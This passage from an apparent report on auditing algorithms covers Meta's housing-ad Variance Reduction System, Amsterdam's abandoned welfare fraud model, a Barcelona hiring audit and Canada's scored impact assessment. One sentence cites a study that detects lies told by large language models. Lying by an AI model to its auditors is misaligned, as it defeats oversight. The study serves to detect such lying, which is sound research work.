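| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat all eight targets, but the targets are loose. Among ads with more than 1,000 impressions, 14.5% still had a variance above 10% by estimated race, and the target allowed up to 19%.

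The targets rose in stages, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. In the first period, January to April 2023, Meta had to keep only 72.2% of the ads with more than 1,000 impressions within the 10% limit for estimated race. It achieved 77.2%, according to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023). Meta improved on that result in 2024, reaching 85.5%.

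These figures are inexact because Meta deliberately adds random noise to its counts by race so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race, a technique known as differential privacy. In 2023 Guidehouse tested the effect on artificial data, which Meta processed 30 times. The average variance was 6.7% with the noise and 5.0% without it, and the noise cut the share of ads within the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%. For one ad, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%, depending only on the noise. On average, the noise seems to make Meta's results look worse than they are. But it also makes the measured variance of any single ad unreliable, and the reviewer relied partly on Meta's own analysis to conclude that noise would not normally inflate coverage.

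### An independent test

Imana and colleagues ran what they describe as the first fully independent evaluation of the VRS. They bought pairs of identical ads, one with the VRS and one without, and compared who saw them. An advertiser turns the VRS on by declaring that an ad is about housing. Meta requires that declaration for real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for other things and declared one of each pair as housing. The six ads they chose had a known or suspected skew: a hair product associated with Black women, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

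The researchers built their audiences from North Carolina's public voter records, which list race and sex. Each audience was a list of 30,000 people with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it does report their media market, a region that shares local television. To test for race, the researchers included only Black people from some markets and only White people from others, so they could infer race from location. They ran each ad for 24 hours on a $20 budget. Testing six ads for two characteristics (race and sex) with three different audiences made 36 pairs.

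In all 18 pairs tested for variance by race, the variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. With the VRS, it was below 5% in 15 of the pairs. Variance by sex needed less correction, since it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 ads without the VRS.

The weakest part of this design is the baseline. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that used the VRS. This tends to make those ads look good, because they are compared with their own average. However, the researchers checked how many people on their lists Meta had matched to real accounts. The matched audience was about 43% Black and 57% White, almost the same as the 42% and 58% they had estimated, so the fall in variance is probably real.

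On average, an ad with the VRS reached 9.82% fewer people than one without it, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. Part of this gap may come from differences in competition from other advertisers, because the two ads in each pair had separate audiences to keep them from bidding against each other.

Imana and colleagues think a different design could avoid this cost. They split the $20 into four campaigns of $5, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In the vast majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than a single ad using the VRS. Ordinary advertisers often don't know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to split the budget for them. The researchers don't propose this as a finished solution, but the result is good evidence that advertisers could reach a fairer audience for less than they pay under the VRS.

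Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads in 2023, without the legally binding targets that the court order set for housing ads. The researchers ran the hair product ad under each label, on three audiences. About 43–44% of the people who saw it were Black when it was declared as housing, 55–60% when it was declared as employment or credit, and 60–65% when the VRS was off. This is a small test with only one ad, but it suggests that the system did much less where Meta had no binding targets to meet.

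### Three gaps in the terms

The first gap is that the settlement counts impressions rather than people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the ad's variance is zero, even though it reaches 100 times as many men as women. They recommend counting the people an ad reaches in each group.

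The settlement also permits levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. The targets don't prevent an ad's total impressions from falling. In four of six paired tests with the hair product ad, both groups saw the ad less when the VRS was on. One remedy would be to require that total impressions not fall.

Finally, the targets allow Meta to apply the system selectively, because an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. Comparable data on housing ads was not public, so Imana and colleagues used 32,867 political ads to estimate how large the effect could be. These ads had 1.3 billion impressions in total, most of which came from a few large campaigns. The target of 81% for estimated race lets Meta leave out 19% of ads. If it left out the 19% with the most impressions, the limit would not apply to about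 79% of impressions.

The researchers show that the terms allow this, but not that Meta did it. The Justice Department said the VRS would operate on all housing ads, and in 2024 coverage was slightly higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for the wider set. But an ad with 1,000 impressions is still small, so this is weak evidence about the largest campaigns. Guidehouse received the number of impressions for each ad and could have largely settled the question by calculating coverage weighted by impressions.

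Ebadolahi (2025) adds in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that the VRS does not account for other protected traits, such as disability and national origin, or for combinations of traits. Ebadolahi relies on the same study and received feedback from two of its researchers, so the paper does not independently confirm the study's findings.

Meta publicly defended the system before the study. Its civil rights chief, Austin (2023), wrote in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that approaches to algorithmic fairness "are still evolving", particularly in digital advertising, but that Meta could not wait for consensus before acting. This reasonably answers complaints about an imperfect measure, but it doesn't address the extra cost to advertisers, which became public only later. The government shares responsibility for the gaps because it negotiated the targets and concluded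 that the VRS would substantially reduce the variances.

### What the reviewer could not check

Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, Guidehouse, but the terms gave more protection than New York's do. The Justice Department could reject Meta's candidate and propose its own, and the court would choose if they could not agree. The reviewer could not have previously worked for either side on the matter, and had to disclose any other work for them in the past five years. It sent its findings to the government as well as to Meta, so Meta could not hide a bad result. If Meta missed its targets, it had to explain why and say what it would do about it. After two misses in a row, either side could start a dispute process that could end in court.

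The reviewer's main weakness was that its evidence came from Meta. For each housing ad, Meta supplied an anonymous identifier, the past impressions of each group in the eligible audience, the ad's own impressions by group, and the variance. Guidehouse recalculated variance and coverage from these totals, and its results differed from Meta's by 0.0% on every target. This shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly but not that the totals are right, because anyone who applies the same formula to the same numbers should get the same answer.

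Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it created artificial data to test how Meta sampled users, estimated race and added up impressions. It found that the sampling was consistent with random selection, but that some real samples were too small and that Meta's calculations omitted some impressions, for example when a user's sex was unknown. It concluded that the combined effect of these problems was smaller than the margin by which Meta had beaten its targets. In June 2024 Guidehouse noted that its figures did not cover all the housing ads that advertisers had placed in more than one special category.

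Such tests can find a fault in Meta's method but can't establish that the records of real ads are complete and accurate. Guidehouse ran no ads of its own and received no cost data, according to Imana and colleagues, so it couldn't have discovered that the VRS made ads more expensive. The agreement entitled Guidehouse to any information necessary to verify that Meta met the targets, and the court could settle disputes about what was necessary. But the targets didn't cover costs, so Guidehouse would have had a weak claim to that data.

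Test ads would have been cheap to add. The 72 ads in the main experiment had a combined budget of $1,440 and provided evidence that didn't come from Meta's records. Test ads would have served the same purpose as the repeat measurements in the Gujarat trial.

### How much data and access an audit needs

Companies often resist giving auditors access to their models, citing trade secrets and privacy. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much that access helps an audit compared with more data or computing power. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of a model each auditor could inspect, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor was.

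One task was to estimate the gap between two groups in a model's average predictions, using 1,650 small models that the researchers had trained. More queries and a larger auditor helped more with this task than deeper access to the model. Another task was to detect cheating, in which a developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's inner workings was decisive for this task. A third task, detecting lies by four large language models, required some access to the inner workings, but access beyond the first such layer added little.

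Guidehouse's situation fits this pattern. It received totals for every housing ad with at least 300 impressions, which was plenty of data for measuring a gap, but it had little means of checking whether the totals were genuine. Access matters most for this kind of problem. The comparison is only an analogy, since there is no evidence that Meta falsified anything and small models trained on artificial data are very different from Meta's ad auction. Still, it suggests that a regulator should decide what an auditor might need to catch before deciding how much access to demand.

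Even if an employer proves business necessity in a disparate impact case, the plaintiff can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. With AI, this could mean building a rival model as good as the company's, which few plaintiffs can afford. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheaper way to show that such a model exists. The plaintiff trains as few as seven small models, measures the best accuracy they can achieve at each level of disparity, and uses a formula to predict the same trade-off for a model of the company's size. If the company's model is much more discriminatory than the formula predicts for its level of accuracy, a less discriminatory model that is just as accurate probably exists.

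The company would still have to hand over a small sample of its training data and estimates of how large its model and training dataset are, though not the model itself. The researchers have tested the method only on artificial data, and it measures fairness only by the gap in selection rates. The split-budget test of Meta's ads reached a similar goal more directly, by trying an alternative on the real platform.

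### After June 2026

The settlement's four-year term ended on June 27, 2026, and neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether the VRS kept running. As of November 2025, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket showed no filing after January 2023, so the supervision had apparently not ended early by then. Meta's help page on special ad categories still mentioned housing ads on August 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' policies. Meta therefore probably still treats housing ads separately, but the page could mention them even if the VRS is no longer in use.

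The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case lists five reviewer's reports, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. Reports on five more periods were due before the supervision ended. They may exist, because the agreement required the reviewer to send its reports to Meta and the government but not to publish them. Meta promised in December 2023 to post future reports on its own site, but Austin's page has no update after that month.

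Since the settlement's term ended, Meta no longer has to meet the targets, report on them or pay a reviewer. The Fair Housing Act still applies to its ads. In the settlement, the government gave up its claims over Meta's earlier conduct and promised not to sue over the same practices during the term, so it could now sue over later conduct. That seems unlikely while the Justice Department is attacking disparate impact rules in employment. The settlement never bound private plaintiffs, but without the reviewer's data they would have to gather their own evidence, perhaps by running test ads, as Imana and colleagues did.

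## Amsterdam's test of a welfare fraud model

The checks in New York City and at Meta began when the software was already in use. But Amsterdam spent about four years developing and testing a model to pick out faulty welfare applications, and dropped it in November 2023 after a pilot of a few months. The city was so careful because of two earlier Dutch systems.

### The childcare benefits scandal and SyRI

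The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to help choose which parents to investigate for childcare benefit fraud. Van der Graaf writes in a student thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam that the algorithm selected parents based on factors such as foreign nationality and low income. If officials check poor families more often, they find more errors among them, and a model trained on the results will rate poor families as even riskier.

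Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amnesty International (2023) describes the discriminatory algorithm as one of the causes.

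The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority had processed applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, and in December 2021 fined it €2.75 million, about €79 for each wrongly accused parent. In April 2022 the Data Protection Authority fined it another €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

The second system was SyRI (System Risk Indication), which combined personal data from several government agencies to identify possible welfare fraud. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (Galdón-Clavell, *Applied and Filtered*, 2026). The court objected that nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked.

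In *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine other Dutch government algorithms against its audit framework, and six failed. Amsterdam used the same framework for its own model.

### The model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and sends it to investigators if it looks suspicious. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and make unannounced home visits. Payments may be late in the meantime. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, told the journalists that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

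In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since applicants who are overpaid have to return the excess.

Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, along with postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigations department, where one employee checked whether the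 application merited investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. This was the model's main weakness, because caseworkers had picked the cases and assigned the labels. The city acknowledged that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

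### Approvals and objections

The city completed a data protection impact assessment, a human rights impact assessment and an AI impact assessment. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

In late 2021 the team presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected that variables such as year of birth were discriminatory, that the city lacked democratic control over its use of algorithms, and that processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.

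In response, the team removed age and other variables but continued the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved, because there was "too much emotion" in the group. That explanation doesn't address the argument about proportionality, which depends on how much fraud there is and how intrusive the checks are. The council's view also seems common among benefit recipients. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which recipients largely rejected AI in welfare decisions, and offering a right of appeal barely changed this.

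Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected on different grounds. He argued that even if the team removed bias against migrants as a whole, the model could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

### The bias test

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Their judgements gave the city a second way to check whether the model was right, which New York's audits lack, although those judgements could be biased as well.

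Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures of fairness for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not meriting investigation whom it flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants whom it wrongly flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

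Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

This choice could still leave non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong more likely to face an investigation than their Dutch counterparts. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group that did not merit investigation, which is about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others. If the city had cut the false positive share of non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, the same as for Dutch applicants, their false positive rate would have been 13.7 / 40.3 = 34%, still well above the Dutch rate of 25.9%. This calculation assumes that the investigators' labels are correct. If investigators judged non-Dutch applicants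 more harshly, the real gap would be larger.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which governments rarely do before introducing a model. They were biased too, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others.

### Reweighting the training data

To correct the model, the team gave more weight during training to past cases of Western nationals who had merited investigation and non-Western nationals who had not, and less weight to cases from the other two groups.

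Suppose the training data contains 100 people from each group, and 40 of the Western nationals and 60 of the non-Western nationals merited investigation. The following weights remove the difference:

| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Merited investigation | 40 × 1.25 = 50 | 60 × 0.83 = 50 |
| Did not merit investigation | 60 × 0.83 = 50 | 40 × 1.25 = 50 |

In the weighted data, half of each group merited investigation, so nationality no longer predicts the label. Characteristics that only stand in for nationality are therefore less useful to the model.

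This nearly closed the gap on past applications, where the first model had wrongly flagged non-Western nationals almost twice as often as Western ones. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The bias against men, which the team had not tried to correct, persisted. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially.

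The city had reason to expect problems, because in 2020 a researcher working at the City of Amsterdam had compared several methods of building fairness into algorithms. She concluded that they "don't always deliver on their promises" and that much depends on the quality of the original data, according to *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* from the Dutch statistics office (CBS).

### The live pilot

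In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. Pulitzer Center's article, reprinted from MIT Technology Review, reports that a human reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, suggests how both could be true: the model applied the label, and an employee then checked the applications it had flagged. But that design would not show which applications caseworkers would have flagged on their own, so the city could compare the model only with their earlier work.

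The model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. The share of flagged applications that merited investigation barely changed. If Bodaar's figure for ordinary investigations is a fair guide, roughly half or more of the model's flags were probably unnecessary. The direction of the bias also reversed:

| Who screened | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
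|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women; Dutch nationals |
| First model, past applications | Men (by 14%); non-Dutch nationals (by about 30%) |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Men; little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Women (by 22%); Dutch nationals |

The city's own account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

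The journalists' account of the model's performance is more convincing because they published their data and code. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records with them. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, they instead wrote tests that city officials ran on the real data before sending back totals. Like the reviewer in the Meta case, the journalists had to trust the totals, but they could decide what to test. They saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, though the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

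"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias results, because 1,600 applications are not many for measuring such gaps. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 88 women (11%) and 72 men (9%). Women would be wrongly flagged 22% more often, but the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. Chance would be a less plausible explanation if the model wrongly flagged far more people than this.

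### Why the correction failed on new applications

The increase in investigations is the easier failure to explain. More than half of the cases in the training data had merited investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on those cases will overestimate risk among the people caseworkers normally screen.

If half of all cases merit investigation, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. If only 7% do, and the characteristics are otherwise equally informative, those odds have to be multiplied by 0.07 / 0.93, which gives about 0.096 to 1, or a probability of 9%. The city was therefore sending people to investigators when the chance of finding something could have been below one in ten. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

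Nobody has established why the bias reversed. One possibility is that reweighting balances groups only as they appear in the old data. Suppose the reweighted model wrongly flags people with several registered addresses and people with a certain level of savings. In the old data, 20% of non-Dutch applicants have several addresses and 20% of Dutch applicants have that level of savings, so the model wrongly flags the same share of each group. If those figures are 15% and 25% among new applicants, the same model wrongly flags Dutch applicants 1.67 times as often as non-Dutch applicants.

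The old data represented new applicants poorly because it covered only people the city had chosen to investigate. Applicants in 2023 may also have differed from those in 2021, and investigators may have judged them differently.

Reweighting cannot be the whole explanation, because the bias by sex also reversed in the pilot. The city had not reweighted by sex, and the reweighted model still put men at a disadvantage when the city tested it on past data. Something else must have changed between that test and the pilot, unless the reversal was due to chance.

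### Did oversight work?

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023 because he could not be certain the model did not discriminate. The city council endorsed his decision the following April. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about another year to test and refine the model.

There is a good case that oversight worked, because the city measured bias before the model affected anyone, ran a limited pilot, and stopped within months when the results were poor. The childcare benefits system, by contrast, wrongly accused people for six years. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Amsterdam's project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, which is little compared with the harm a biased system could have done over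 several years. The pilot also revealed something the tests on past data had missed, which supports de Koning's view that the city had to try the model to find out whether it worked.

The opposing view is that the city asked too late whether to build the model at all. De Zwart had raised that question, and the Participation Council had done so about a year before the pilot. The impact assessments and outside reviews led to changes in the model but did not stop it. City council members learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the city was informing them, not asking them to vote.

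Each view is right about a different decision. The pilot was a good way to test whether the model was accurate and fair, but it could not settle whether the city should search every applicant's data to find a few irregularities. A successful pilot would have left that objection unanswered while making the project much harder to stop. The city could have debated proportionality in 2019 without test results, and elected politicians were the right people to decide it. Canada's scored questionnaire for government systems and the fundamental rights assessment in the EU's AI Act are meant to raise such questions before a system goes into use.

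Researchers and campaigners still disagree about whether governments should use algorithms to profile welfare recipients. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, would allow it under strict conditions, while Amnesty International opposes any use of AI for decisions about welfare recipients. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher, calls it "a difficult question" in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*. Weerts thinks completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible, partly because people can only really establish it after it has occurred.

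When the city stopped the model, it went back to having caseworkers screen applications, although its own analysis had found them to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds this hard to accept, because returning to the old process was also a decision. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, told the journalists that the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory too.

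The city has done less to correct bias in its caseworkers' decisions than in the model. In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, the city government (Gemeente Amsterdam) lists its safeguards against bias in benefit decisions: a second employee checks each decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city does not record applicants' religion or origin. These may help, but none measures whether caseworkers treat groups differently. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

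In September 2025 the city's Algorithm Register listed Smart Check as out of use, but the entry did not include the reason the city had abandoned it. It still contained the city's claims from before the pilot that the model was more accurate than staff and treated almost all groups more equally.

### An audit of a whole hiring process

Amsterdam could run these tests because it had built the model itself. Barcelona Activa, the city agency that matches job seekers with employers, uses the commercial software TalentClue and doesn't know how the software ranks candidates. Galdón-Clavell, of the auditing firm Eticas, audited the agency's whole process, from the employer's request to the shortlist, using about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

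Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, an impact ratio of 0.79. For full-time jobs the ratio was 0.76. The data contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although people that age make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the data.

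Galdón-Clavell could not determine whether the software, the agency's staff or differences between candidates caused the gaps. TalentClue's vendor did not disclose its matching method, and staff kept no record of their search terms or their reasons for rejecting people. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, and 24% of records were missing the candidate's sex.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, without any known attempt to reduce it. Galdón-Clavell concludes that deployers should monitor fairness continuously as well as commission occasional audits. Eticas could profit from that advice, but Amsterdam's pilot supports it, since the reweighted model passed a test on past applications but did badly on new ones. Monitoring would have to cover staff as well as software. Amsterdam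 could compare its caseworkers with its model because it had tested both. Barcelona Activa would first have to start recording what its staff search for and whom they reject.

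## Canada's scored impact assessment for government systems

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when they start designing a system and again before they put it into use. The first assessment comes much earlier than the point at which Amsterdam's city council heard about the welfare fraud model, which was then nearly ready for its pilot. The questionnaire answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels, and the level determines which safeguards the department must provide. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for the federal civil service, launched the directive in March 2019, and departments have had to comply since April 2020.

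### Which systems the directive covers

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets five conditions:

1. One of about 97 federal institutions uses the system.
2. The institution developed or bought it after April 1, 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
3. The system plays some part in an administrative decision, which is one that can affect a person's or business's legal rights, privileges or interests.
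4. It assists or replaces human judgement.
5. It is in use on real people. A pilot counts if its output affects decisions about them, so Amsterdam's would have.

Canada's directive is much broader than New York's hiring law, under which a tool can go unaudited if the employer gives it no more weight than another criterion. It covers a system even if the system only summarises a file for the official who decides. One example is the Claim Summary Tool, which condenses veterans' medical and service records for staff who rule on disability benefits. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) stresses that the tool makes no decisions, but the department still had to assess it. The directive also covers software that uses no AI, provided it does more than apply a clear legal rule such as a minimum age.

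The largest gap in the directive's coverage is probably the Canada Revenue Agency, which is exempt because of the statute that created it. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which began in a tax authority, shows why this exemption matters. The armed forces and national security systems are also exempt, although the government asks departments that use national security systems to follow as much of the directive as they safely can. The directive also excludes research and laboratory tests.

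Systems from before April 2020 stay exempt until a department significantly modifies them. Retraining a model doesn't count as a significant modification unless it significantly changes how the model works. Departments have to judge this themselves, and Amsterdam's experience suggests this can be hard, since reweighting the training data there changed which groups the model wrongly flagged.

### How the form turns answers into a level

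The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its May 2026 version, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning what the department is doing to reduce the risk. The risk questions fall into six areas:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, such as the reasons for automating | 10 | 22 |
| System, such as who developed it | 9 | 17 |
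| Algorithm, such as whether its results can be explained | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the points for the risk questions to get the raw score *R*.
2. Add up the points for the mitigation questions to get *M*, which can be at most 77.
3. If *M* is at least 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 points, multiply *R* by 0.85. Otherwise leave *R* as it is.
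4. Divide the result by 169. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26–50% is Level II (moderate), 51–75% is Level III (high) and 76–100% is Level IV (very high).

The deduction is all or nothing, so a single mitigation point can change a system's level. A system with 95 risk points, or 56% of the maximum, is at Level III, where a human has to make the final decision. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but a 62nd lowers its score to 80.75, or 48%, which puts it at Level II, where the software may decide alone. The deduction does not lower the level of the riskiest systems. One with all 169 risk points would still score 85%, well inside Level IV.

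A bigger weakness is that the form adds points for impact to points for unlike things, such as the type of project, so a simple system with severe effects can end up at a lower level than a complicated one with moderate effects. A system with the maximum score for impact and no points elsewhere would have 52 of 169 points, or 31%, which is Level II. Even with the maximum for the project and the type of decision, it would reach only 82 points, or 49%, and stay at Level II. Real systems would tend to score higher than this, because those that can badly hurt people usually also run on sensitive personal data. Setting a minimum level for the most serious impacts would fix this weakness.

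### Two published assessments

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, has two tools that sort work permit applications from people already in Canada. The tools follow rules written by staff, use no machine learning and cannot refuse anyone. If an application is routine, the tool finds the applicant eligible, and an officer then checks for other grounds for refusal and makes the final decision. Officers handle all other applications from the start.

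Employment and Social Development Canada, which runs employment insurance, built a machine learning model to clear a backlog of benefit recalculations. About 300,000 recalculations arise each year because new information about a claim can change the benefit. The model predicts whether each old recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department can close the ones that would change nothing and have officers work on the rest.

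The points below come from IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) and Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. Both departments used an older form that allowed up to 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points, according to an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

| | Work permits | Employment insurance |
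|---|---|---|
| Project | 9 | 2 |
| Algorithm | 0 | 0 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 1 |
| Impact | 20 | 9 |
| Data | 22 | 18 |
| Raw score | 52 (41%) | 30 (24%) |
| Mitigation score | 35 (76%) | 29 (63%) |
| Level | II | I |

Neither project reached 80% for mitigation, so neither got the deduction. The work permit tools missed the threshold by two points, but even with the deduction they would have scored 44.2 out of 126, or 35%, which is still Level II.

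The insurance model scored three points below Level II, and a different answer to one question could have raised it to that level. The question is whether the system makes decisions or assessments that require judgement or discretion. IRCC answered yes for its fixed rules and got four points. The insurance department answered no for a model that predicts which claims are worth an officer's time. That answer is hard to defend, since the directive applies only to systems that assist or replace judgement. A yes would have given the model 34 points, or 27%.

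The written answers are weaker than the score calculations. The insurance department pasted the same paragraph about reducing officers' workload under six questions, including the ones on why the effects on people's rights, equality and privacy would be small. It also said the system connects to other IT systems, but took a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no connections to other systems.

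It also reported that the model correctly identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%". This could mean that the model identifies 90% of the unchanged claims, or that 90% of the claims it labels unchanged are unchanged. In the second case, recalculation would have changed the benefit for 10% of the claims the department closed, and some of those claimants would have been owed money. The department rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", which added one point to the score. Its safeguards are random spot checks and a promise to recalculate the benefit if a claimant asks about the file. But at Level I the department did not have to tell claimants about the model, so they had little reason to ask.

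IRCC's assessment is more careful, but it rests on the hasty argument that tools which only approve people cannot harm anyone. If the rules class 80% of applications from one country as routine and 40% from another, applicants from the second country will wait longer on average, even though the tool refuses nobody. IRCC expects officers to have more time for complex cases, which may shorten the wait for everyone, and says experts review the rules for discrimination. Outsiders can't check the rules because IRCC keeps them secret to protect the immigration system. This secrecy added no points to the assessment's score, since the form's only question on the subject is whether the algorithm is a trade secret.

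### What each level demands

The main duties at each level, in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, were as follows:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | Same as Level III |
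| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with every refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Analysis of effects by sex and other traits | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Final decision | May be automated | May be automated | By a human | By a human |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

At every impact level, departments must test for bias before launch, monitor results, tell people how to challenge a decision, and publish the assessment.

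The move from Level I to Level II matters most to the people affected, because Level II is the first to require outside review and to give them a right to an individual explanation. The department is most affected at Level III, where it can no longer automate the final decision and needs top-level approval. A team that wants to finish its project therefore has a reason to keep its score below each threshold.

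The Treasury Board amended the directive in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets out the consultation draft, which would have closed some of these gaps. The draft extended notice to Level I and required an assistant deputy minister, the senior official responsible for the program, to approve systems at Levels I and II. Peer reviewers would examine the assessment as well as the system. Departments would have to record complaints and staff overrides of the software, and use them to correct problems. But the draft dropped the duty to release government-owned source code and the section on consequences for breaking the directive.

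That section was vague, allowing any measure under the Financial Administration Act that the Treasury Board considered appropriate, and it set no fines. The directive is the government's instruction to itself, so enforcement depends on whether senior officials want it.

### How much of the government has complied

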